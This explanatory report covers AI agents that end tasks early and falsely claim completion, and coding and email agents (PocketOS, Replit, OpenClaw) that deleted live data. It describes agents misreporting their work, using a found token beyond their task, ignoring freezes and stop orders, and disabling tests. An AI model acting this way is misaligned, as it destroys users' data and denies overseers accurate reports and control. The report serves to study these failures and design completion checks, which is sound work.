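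A service agent should therefore normally hang up only after the caller agrees, and "No, that's it" in reply to a question about further concerns is enough. If she becomes abusive, the agent can warn her and then end the call or transfer it, ideally after finishing any change it has already begun. If the line has gone quiet, there may be nobody there to agree, so the agent should ask whether she is still there, wait, and say how to get back in touch before it hangs up. It shouldn't treat her silence as permission to cancel the old booking.

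## Agents that declare a task finished too early

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max that stopped work on a research project after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had an open scientific question and a computer for running experiments. Its instructions set out six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing the finished paper, and told it to save a result before it stopped. It wrote a hypothesis, listed what would disprove it, and ended with "Ready for your next instruction," without having run an experiment or saved a result.

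The agent's message ended this run because nobody was there to reply. The agent had completed one stage and never claimed that the project was finished. In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results and asked what to focus on next. The surrounding software then shut the job down. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 ended its turn while it was still training a model because it expected a scheduled wake-up that never came.

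When an unattended agent stops too soon, nobody is there to object, so its developers need a completion check. This is a test outside the agent's own judgement that must pass before the agent may declare a task finished.

### Defining the two errors

*Diagnosing with Insights* turns stopping too early and failing to stop into conditions that software can test on the record of a run. Let *o* be the agent's last output and *R* the end conditions in its instructions, including any required format. The run counts as premature termination if

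not goalMet(*o*, *R*).

The paper calls failing to stop a termination miss. Let *f* be the agent's final answer and *N* the set of steps it took afterwards. The run counts as a termination miss if

|*N*| > 0 and continued(*f*, *N*).

A language model can judge whether the last output satisfies the conditions (goalMet) and whether the later steps are further reasoning or tool calls (continued).

The 65-second run counts as premature termination. But goalMet depends only on the final output, so an agent that convincingly describes experiments it never ran could pass. The formula for a termination miss applies only after an agent gives a final answer. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes one that created a new Excel sheet, failed to signal that it was done, and kept adding sheets. That agent failed to stop but never gave a final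 answer, so it would count only as a loop under these formulas.

The researchers built their test set by inserting failures into successful runs, with roughly equal numbers of each type, so it doesn't show how often these failures occur naturally.

### How often agents stop early

Fei and colleagues gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and agent software. An AI judge that could read the logs and files found premature termination in 129 of the 800 runs, or 16%. Among the six models run in Anthropic's Claude Code, rates ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 23% for Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate, 44%, but ran in different software. The researchers define premature termination as giving up at the first sign of friction, which is narrower than stopping with work undone. They consider this group of labels less reliable than those that can be checked directly against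 a file.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) also shows agents ending tasks early. Its 47 simulated cases are built from the work of real patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, a patient with two kinds of public insurance needs a new walker. The advocate has to find out which plan pays, get a prescription and place the order. An agent may take up to 150 actions and closes the case with a tool called "finish".

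Fourteen models worked through every case three times, for 1,974 runs in total, and left required work undone in 1,053 of them. In 744 of the incomplete runs (71%), the agent called "finish" too early, while only 219 reached the action limit. These early finishes made up 38% of all runs, and only 3% of them came before the agent had carried out any operation.

Many of these agents didn't claim to have done everything. Reviewers found that 717 closing summaries clearly claimed completion, and 233 of those (32%) came from incomplete runs, so at most a third of the 744 early finishes came with a clear false claim. A third of all summaries described both finished and unfinished work. These shares are approximate, because the reviewers often disagreed at first about what a summary claimed. Stopping early does much less harm if the agent lists what remains, because somebody else can then finish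 the work.

Recent models still stop early. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, left 87 of its 141 runs incomplete, and all of those ended before the action limit. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did best, reaching all the required outcomes in 82% of its runs. Of its clear claims of completion, 12% were false, compared with 70% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The test includes no models released after August 2026.

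Some of the early finishes may have been reasonable. Expert advocates supplied the required outcomes, and the agent had a brief but couldn't see the experts' list. It could stop because it judged the patient's needs differently, much as the airline's agent could finish a rebooking without information about the seat. Vasudevan and colleagues also have no human results for comparison.

### Why self-checks miss unfinished work

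Requiring an agent to review its work before it stops does not ensure that it will fix the flaws it finds. Fei and colleagues' agents had to do such a review, and in 82.5% of the runs the judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw and then delivered the work without fixing it. One agent reported that a simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. It noted in its review that the neural network had almost certainly failed to train, which made the main finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a one-line comparison with a naive forecast could have addressed the problem, but the agent did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

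This agent had correctly judged its own work, but the software did not require it to act on that judgement. A better reviewer would not be enough unless a negative review kept the task open.

An outside party that can see the result may help more. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a study by Laksh Advani of agents in a successor to τ-bench. False reports of success made up 45 to 48% of the failures in tests where only the agent could change the system, but 3% in a test where the simulated user could change it too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes that last test as the only one where an independent simulator could verify the outcome. The tests also covered different tasks, so verification may not account for the whole difference.

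### Tying every claim to a tool result

Under Evidence-Carrying Termination, the check that Liu tested, the agent no longer decides when to stop. Suppose an airline asks an agent how many more bags the airline lost at Lisbon in June than in May.

Before the run, a trusted person writes a task contract, which the agent can't change during the run. In this example, the contract requires three answers: the count for May, the count for June and the difference. Each count must cover Lisbon and the right month and come from one record, and the agent must get the difference by subtracting May's count from June's.

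As the agent works, the software around it keeps a ledger of tool results. Each result gets a receipt that records which tool produced it, whether the call succeeded, and what place and period it covers. The receipt also includes hashes, short codes computed from the request and the response, which reveal any later change to either. For example, receipt 1 might give 412 lost bags for Lisbon in May, and receipt 2 might give 455 for June.

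To finish, the agent submits a certificate with one line for each required answer. The line for the difference gives the value 43, cites receipts 1 and 2, and names subtraction as the operation. The certificate also includes hashes of the task description and the ledger, so the agent can't reuse a certificate from another task.

An ordinary program then checks that the certificate belongs to this task and ledger, that every required answer is there, and that the contract allows the operation. It also checks that each cited receipt exists, records a successful call, and covers the right place and period. Finally, it redoes the calculation from the recorded values. Here 455 − 412 = 43, as claimed, so the program returns "complete". If any check fails, it returns "continue" with a code for the reason, and the agent has to keep working.

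The table applies seven of the faults in Liu's tests to the lost bags.

| What the agent submits | Why the program refuses |
|---|---|
| "Done", with no figures | All the required answers are missing |
| The two counts without the difference | One required answer is missing |
| A count for Porto | The receipt covers the wrong airport |
| A count for April instead of May | The receipt covers the wrong month |
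| A count from a response that contains an error message | The tool call did not really succeed |
| A difference of 53 | Replaying the subtraction gives 43 |
| A count that cites receipt 7 | The ledger has no receipt 7 |

In an eighth fault, the agent keeps repeating a call although another way forward is available. Here too the right decision is to continue.

### What the tests show

Liu's static test used 36 synthetic tasks, each frozen once in a sound state and once with each of the eight faults. This gave 36 states in which the agent should stop and 288 in which it should continue. The table compares several ways of deciding whether to stop.

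| What decides | Faulty states passed, of 288 | Sound states blocked, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's "done" signal | 252 | 0 |
| The agent's self-check | 252 | 0 |
| A language model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| A check that knows the correct answers | 144 | 0 |
| The certificate | 0 | 0 |

252 is exactly seven eighths of 288, which suggests that the "done" signal and the self-check accepted every faulty state except those with the repeated call. Neither seems to have responded to what Liu had changed. The language model caught most of the faults but blocked half of the sound work.

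Even the check that knew the correct answers passed 144 faulty states, presumably because the answer in them was right and only the evidence was bad. An agent might give the correct count for Lisbon but cite the receipt for Porto. Liu counts this as an unsafe completion, and for an auditor it would be. An airline that only wants the number would still have the correct count, so 252 overstates how often stopping would have given it a wrong or incomplete answer.

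Liu also removed the checks one at a time. All 36 incomplete certificates passed without the check for missing answers, and all 36 wrong values passed without the replay. Removing the check for failed tool calls or the check for missing receipts changed nothing, because the other checks caught the same faults.

In the live test, an agent that was refused permission to stop could keep working. Liu compared the certificate with a controller, an existing program that checks whether the agent may stop and allows one attempt at recovery. From the 66 unfinished starting points, the controller let the agent stop too early 40 times, and the certificate never did.

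Liu's result of zero premature endings was close to guaranteed, because the program returns "complete" only when the recorded evidence supports the answer, and Liu counts an ending as premature when that support is missing. Any other result would have pointed to a bug or a badly written contract.

The number of jobs completed is a better measure of how useful the check is. Agents reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs with the certificate and 92 with the controller. Neither method held back any of the 66 agents that started with finished work, so from the unfinished starting points, agents completed 31 jobs with the certificate and 26 with the controller. Preventing 40 early endings therefore produced only five more finished jobs, a difference that could be due to chance. The other 35 agents ran out of budget, which allowed them only four decisions and three further tool calls. A refusal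 doesn't supply the missing work, but it stops an agent from claiming success and leaves a record that the job is unfinished.

Compared with the controller, the certificate raised the average number of turns per run from 1.09 to 1.99 and added an average of 4,653 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), 2.3 seconds and about a quarter of a cent. The added expense seems worthwhile for any task where a false "done" would waste even a minute of somebody's time.

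### How far to trust the certificate

The paper acknowledges that Liu built the faults around the same obligations that the program enforces, which favours the certificate. The live test added three kinds of fault to those in the static one. The certificate allowed none of the 18 early endings there and the controller allowed six, but these new faults also broke terms of the contract. All the tasks were lookups and calculations on invented data. A program can check that work by repeating it, but can't do the same for a judgement such as whether a research paper's argument holds up.

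The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025. A current model reading the full record might well pass fewer faulty states and block fewer sound ones, so the certificate's lead over a good AI reviewer is probably smaller now. However, the program's verdict doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

The contract is the weakest point. If the airline also wanted to know why losses rose in June, but nobody wrote that into the contract, the agent could certify 43 and stop, and every check would pass even though the job was incomplete. The tool that writes the receipts could also record false information, and the program would accept it as long as the ledger was consistent.

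A phone call makes this harder, because some requirements, such as the caller's seat, become known only during the job. Letting the agent rewrite the contract would defeat the contract's purpose. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent add requirements but never remove them, and to let the caller decide whether she needs anything else.

### Simpler checks and a check that backfired

Many tasks don't need a certificate. Checking that the result file wasn't empty would have caught the 65-second run. Fei and colleagues suggest refusing a report as long as the agent judges its own result uninterpretable in its review, but they didn't try this. An agent under that rule might review its own results more leniently.

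Liu cites several other completion checks. Goal-Autopilot accepts a task as done only when checks run by software confirm it. This suits programming, where a test either passes or fails, but like the contract, it can miss an important requirement if nobody wrote a test for it. TRACE, a system for coding agents, also runs checks when the agent tries to stop, and it turns users' corrections into rules that the software enforces. It can therefore add requirements that nobody wrote down at the start, though usually only after an agent has missed them once.

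A badly designed check can itself end tasks early. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* tested one that required agents to include a progress marker in their messages as they worked. The check ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing, typically while the agent was still clarifying the task, and only 1.6% because the agent claimed completion prematurely. Some of the runs stopped for a missing marker might have succeeded. Liu's program avoids this problem by sending the agent back to work with a reason instead of ending the run.

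### What makes agents stop

One proposed cause is that agents mistake signs of partial success for success. A case in *Are We There Yet?* fits this explanation. An agent asked to save a Word file as a PDF opened the export menu and chose PDF, but never clicked the final "Save" button. The patient-advocacy runs also fit loosely, since nearly all the agents that finished early had done some of the work.

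Partial success can't explain most of the false reports of success that *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found in agents that navigate and handle objects, however. Across the ten models it analysed, 65 to 88% of these reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. The agents may have misread what they saw and believed that they had made progress. But they could often recognise a finished task, because when they correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of achieving it.

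Forgotten requirements are another plausible cause. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies of agent failures and describes how a long conversation can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so that the earliest instructions silently drop out. It lists "stopping too early" separately, as a fault that can begin in planning or execution, and doesn't measure how often lost instructions cause it. Lost text is unlikely to explain a run that lasted 65 seconds. It also poorly explains the patient-advocacy cases, because the software gave the agent an updated file of facts, contacts and results after every action.

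Those cases provide the best experimental evidence, because Vasudevan and colleagues changed one condition at a time for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. When they gave the agents a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark. They conclude that these agents mainly fail to find the route and can usually follow it once they have it. This suggests that many agents stopped because they didn't know what else to do. But a route also shows the agent what a complete job involves, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the agents didn't know the next step or didn't realize there was one.

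Removing obstacles such as deadlines, long delays and misleading contacts helped much less. The share of runs that reached every outcome rose by 2.1 points for Muse Spark and fell by 7.8 points for Gemini. So giving up when something goes wrong is unlikely to be the main reason these two models leave work unfinished. Reducing Muse Spark's reasoning lowered its share by 8.5 points, so too little reasoning may explain some of the unfinished work.

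Agents may also stop because they are short of time or money. Fei and colleagues set fixed limits on both, so they can't rule this out. Such a shortage doesn't explain Gemini's early endings in the patient-advocacy test, where the agent could see how many actions remained and used an average of 46 out of 150.

Training may also lead models to stop early. If it rewards a convincing final answer whether or not the work is complete, a model could learn to produce that answer early. Training on chats could also teach a model to hand the turn back after each piece of work, which would fit "Ready for your next instruction." Rates differed among the six models in Claude Code, so the choice of model matters, but these models differ in ability as well as training. None of these studies varied the training, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A developer could test it by training two copies of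 one model, rewarding only one for passing an outside completion check, and counting how often each stops early on tasks neither has seen.

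## Coding agents that deleted live data

A developer can usually send an agent back to work if it stops too early. Recovery is much harder when an agent deletes a company's live database, as coding agents did at SaaStr in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026. In February 2026, an email agent deleted a researcher's messages after she had told it to wait for her approval.

Most of the evidence consists of posts and screenshots from people who lost data and statements from the companies whose services the agents used. These accounts differ in places because the people were angry and the companies had customers to reassure.

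### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data on Railway, which hosts software and databases. PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X on 25 April 2026, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

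The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before they reach customers. It came across credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

To do that, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway commands. The volume turned out to hold the production database, the live one that customers relied on.

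The table combines Crane's post with the later report by Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume in nine seconds, by Crane's count. He alerts Railway within ten minutes. |
| Saturday 25 April | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them. Crane restores a three-month-old backup and helps rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. After more than 30 hours, Railway still can't tell him whether it can recover the rest. |
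| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account. |

Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. But deletions through the API took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers' deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out whatever command they sent, and Railway hadn't added the delay to this older route. It added the delay after the incident.

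Railway's staff knew about the gap. On 13 April, another customer who had lost a volume asked in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, whether any copy survived. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale of reversibility, a deleted volume was therefore restorable if it was deleted through the website, but at best hard to recover if it was deleted through the API.

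Crane thought his recent backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable on the website, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. He doesn't say which copy Railway used, but he writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is slightly more cautious and describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

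The deletion turned out to be reversible, but PocketOS's customers still spent a Saturday without their bookings. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. That fits with the 30 hours in Crane's post only if the 30 minutes are counted from a later conversation, because Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. It also isn't clear whether the customer who lost a volume on 13 April could have had the same help.

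Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the website didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both have a point, because Railway's narrower tokens limited where a token worked, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token for staging alone would have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, presumably including the live service's, and one for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

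The agent's last chance to ask a useful question came just before it sent the delete request. Crane or any colleague who knew where the live data was could have answered, but the wording would have mattered. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it might have asked "Can I delete the staging volume?", and Crane might well have agreed. It would have been safer to ask which credentials to use a few steps earlier, when they didn't match.

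Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The closest it had to permission was a working token, which let it delete the volume but didn't show that anyone wanted it to.

### Replit and a freeze that existed only in the chat

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that Replit had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and then that it had deleted his database.

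The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Companies normally enforce a freeze by blocking changes, but his consisted of instructions in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one of them: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven such warnings in capital letters.

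Replit gave the app a single database for both development and live use, so an agent that was only trying something out could change the real records. SaaStr wonders whether it was partly to blame, since it had never occurred to anyone there that development and live use would share a database.

The agent then made at least two misleading statements. In the first, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, it said that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. Later the agent named a command it had run itself, which developers typically use to update a database's structure to match their code.

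The second was that nobody could restore the data. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he found that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, so it may have made up an answer rather than hidden one it knew. Either way, Lemkin would not have recovered the data if he had given up.

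Asking Lemkin a question would have helped at any point before the agent ran the command. The empty result was a good reason to stop and tell him, and he could have answered because he knew the database should contain more than two thousand records. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent later wrote that it had assumed the command would be safe. But Lemkin had asked it to get permission for all changes, with no exception for safe ones.

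After the deletion, it was still useful to ask about recovery, but the question was one for Replit's staff or documentation, not the agent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged what the agent told him.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had good reason for doubt, since on 20 July the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted that there was no way to enforce one.

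### An instruction lost from a full inbox

The third agent deleted emails, though its user had asked it to wait. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a computer in her home or office and that she messaged from her phone. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

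This had worked on a small test inbox, for several weeks according to TechBriefly (2026). Her real inbox was much larger, and Yue explains that its size triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary to make room for the model to continue. The summary left out her instruction to wait. Zhou and colleagues had described instructions dropping out of long conversations as a general type of failure, and Yue's case is an unusually clear example.

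The screenshots show that the agent kept running commands despite Yue's replies. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. One of the commands had the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue then ran to the computer and shut the agent down there. It isn't clear why her messages had no effect, but some agents read new messages only when they finish their current run, which would explain it.

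Reports also disagree about how much she lost. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. She may have been able to restore them, since the command's comment was about moving messages to the trash, and email services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

The agent should have asked Yue before it trashed the first message. Within minutes she was responding without being asked. Once her condition had gone from the summary, the agent could easily have mistaken the rest of her request, to work out what to archive or delete, for an order to do it. This failure differs from the one at Replit, where Lemkin says he had repeated the rule many times. Repeating it might have helped Yue, but a rule that the software checked before every deletion would have survived compaction however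 long the session ran.

### Why the "confessions" are weak evidence

All three agents produced something like an apology when their users confronted them. Crane presented his agent's reply as a written confession, and many headlines did the same. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, objects that an agent can no more confess than "a beetle walking on a keyboard". This is a fair objection to treating the reply as an account of motive, but it is a bit too dismissive of the reply's content, because an agent that can read its session log may correctly report which commands it ran.

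When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model writes a plausible continuation of a conversation that now includes the deletion, the rules and an accusation. The answer need not match whatever led to the earlier command. The Replit agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and it rated the severity of its actions 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a rating, but neither statement tells us much about why it ran the command.

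Parts of these texts are also hard to reconcile with the facts. According to the Replit agent's explanation, it found the database empty and then ran the command. If the database was already empty, that command can't have emptied it. Perhaps the agent's check failed, the agent looked in the wrong place, or an earlier action had deleted the records. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted live data, but not this sequence of events.

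The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent correctly wrote that the deletion was far worse than the rule's examples, and it counted the deletion as a violation. A careful reader might agree that the rule applied in spirit, but the text doesn't show that the agent considered the rule and decided to ignore it.

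Yue's agent wrote "I violated it", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By her account, the agent no longer had her instruction in its context, though its words suggest that it knowingly ignored her. She had just told it that it was deleting emails without her approval, so the apology may only reflect her message. It also promised that this wouldn't happen again, but the next compaction could erase that promise in the same way.

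The press presented some of these statements as fact. Analytics India Magazine reported that the Replit deletion could not be reversed and cited the agent's output as confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more careful, warning that some of the details came from the chatbot and should be treated with skepticism.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts would be somewhat better evidence, since the agent isn't yet responding to an accusation. Measurements of the model's internal activity during the action could be better still. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. If that holds for other models,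 some agents may know that they are doing something they shouldn't. But PocketOS's agent ran on an older model, and nobody has reported a similar analysis of that incident.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that these models tend to keep going when something blocks them. PocketOS's agent met an obstacle, looked outside its task for a token and used it to remove what it took to be the cause. In Chen and colleagues' repair tests, a few blocked agents did milder versions of this, guessing passwords or disabling the tests they had to pass. Abdelwahab, drawing on experience with Railway's customers, likewise writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue.

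The other explanation is that the surrounding systems gave the agents too much power and left people too little time to intervene. Railway's API carried out a permanent deletion after one request, made with a token that its owner thought was for domains. Replit let an agent experiment on live records. Crane blames the systems more than the model's choices. Alvim also blames the setup, but holds Crane responsible for it.

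Each party has a reason to prefer its own version. Crane needed to explain the outage to his customers, and Cooper described the culprit to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI". Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Still, Railway's changes to its API suggest it accepted some of the criticism.

The two explanations are compatible, because a change to either the model or the system around it could have prevented the loss. A more cautious model would have asked about the credentials. Even if the model had made the same mistake, a 48-hour delay on deletion would have limited the harm to a few minutes' inconvenience. A token with narrower permissions might have blocked the deletion altogether.

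The best argument for blaming the systems is that a tired engineer with the same token could have made the same mistake. Something similar may have happened to the customer who lost a volume on 13 April, since the thread doesn't establish whether a person or an agent sent that request. The best argument for blaming the model is that Railway's API had worked this way for years. Immediate deletion was a tolerable risk with callers such as deployment scripts, which send only the commands somebody wrote into them and don't search through files for a more powerful token when a command fails. The risk became much greater when agents started to improvise.

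A company is better off fixing its systems first, because it can check in an afternoon whether a token can delete its database, but it can't check whether a model will ever try to. But an agent that tidies an inbox has to be able to remove messages, so Yue could not have solved her problem just by taking away that permission. When a job requires a dangerous tool, the model's own caution matters more, and developers have begun to measure it.

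### How often current models do this

The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test for accidental data destruction. The test measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids unintended destructive actions. The report is dated 23 April 2026, the day before a competitor's model deleted PocketOS's database.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the absolute rates remained low. But Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes a serious case in which the developer Bruno Lemos's entire production database was gone after he used GPT-5.6 Sol. He posted a screenshot in which the model attributed the loss to destructive tests it had run by mistake. This explanation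 also came after the fact, but it is more specific than "I panicked", and a log of the commands could confirm it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement in the company's next major model. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's internal use, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests that imitated web browsing and office work, it was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, a category that covers data loss, unauthorised transactions, excessive access and getting around controls.

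The flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so deletions may have fallen by more or less than half. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from fewer visible signs rather than better behaviour. This matters less for deletions, because a command that deletes a volume appears in the record regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

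In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model overstepped its limits in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, with some cases involving disabled checks. This figure comes from monitoring rather than a simulation. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. The agent at PocketOS was also apparently trying to finish a routine job.

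A rate below one in 10,000 sounds negligible, but a completion is a single response from the model, and a long coding session can contain hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the cases were spread evenly, the chance of at least one in a session of 200 completions would be

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

The true figure is probably lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and the cases may cluster in a few difficult sessions. Most cases would also do far less harm than deleting a database. But a company that runs a thousand long sessions a week could still expect the agent to overstep in up to about twenty of them, and the damage would depend largely on which access tokens and databases the agent can reach.

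## Permission prompts, delays and undo

Most agent products try to prevent such damage by making the agent ask before it acts. This works only if the agent asks about the right actions and the person answering notices when something is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on both, and experiments in 2026 compared several ways of asking.

### How two companies' agents ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Some 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter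 of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

OpenAI left more of the decision to the model. It trained ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, to ask before finalising anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). In tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI thinks is an underestimate, and in every case involving a financial transaction. In sensitive places such as the user's bank account, a "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

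According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, by July 2026 developers could supply their own confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when the model must stop for approval. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra compares models with and without such a policy in simulated office and browsing tasks, which OpenAI filled with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. The table shows how often things went wrong.

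| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy prevented about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. Astra made far fewer mistakes than Sol without the policy, so there was less to prevent. But even with written instructions to ask, Astra made some unauthorised transactions. A company that can't accept any needs a check that runs whether or not the model asks.

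### When a question is worth asking

Answering prompts takes the user's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about every action. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants an action, and *L* the loss if the agent takes an action they don't want. Let *m* be the share of unwanted actions that a user catches when asked, and *c* the burden of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, it pays *c* and still loses (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*L* on unwanted actions that the user approves by mistake. Asking is therefore cheaper when

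(1 − *p*)*mL* > *c*,

or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *c*/(*mL*). This is the same kind of comparison as the cut-in rule for voice systems, with *m* added because the user may miss the mistake.

The table applies the rule to an action that would cost $10,000 if unwanted, where asking first costs 50 cents of the user's time. These numbers are illustrative. The last two columns show the expected cost per action when the agent is 99.9% sure that the user wants it.

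| Situation | Ask unless *p* is above | Cost if it acts without asking | Cost if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User catches every mistake, no undo | 0.99995 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| User catches one mistake in ten, no undo | 0.9995 | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| User catches every mistake, undo recovers 95% of the loss | 0.999 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| User catches one mistake in ten, undo recovers 95% of the loss | 0.99 | $0.50 | $0.95 |

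In the first row, the agent would have to be 99.995% sure to skip the question. An agent can rarely be that sure what a user wants, so it should always ask an attentive user before an action like this.

The threshold is lower when the user is inattentive, but the action is no safer. In the second row, the agent loses about $10 per action whether or not it asks, because the question is nearly useless. A good undo with no question costs only 50 cents, the same as asking a perfectly attentive user. With a good undo, asking an inattentive user costs more than it saves.

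The rule leaves out two drawbacks of asking. Users sometimes refuse an action they want, and each needless question may make them less careful with the next one. Both are reasons to ask somewhat less often than the rule suggests.

### Why people stop reading prompts

When nearly all requests are harmless, a user who clicks "yes" without reading is nearly always right and gets back to work sooner. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that people took a median of 16 seconds to decide on a simple approval prompt. If one request in a thousand would do damage, a user working at that pace would spend about four and a half hours on prompts for every damaging one. The company that owns the database might well consider that time worthwhile, but it's a lot to expect from the person clicking.

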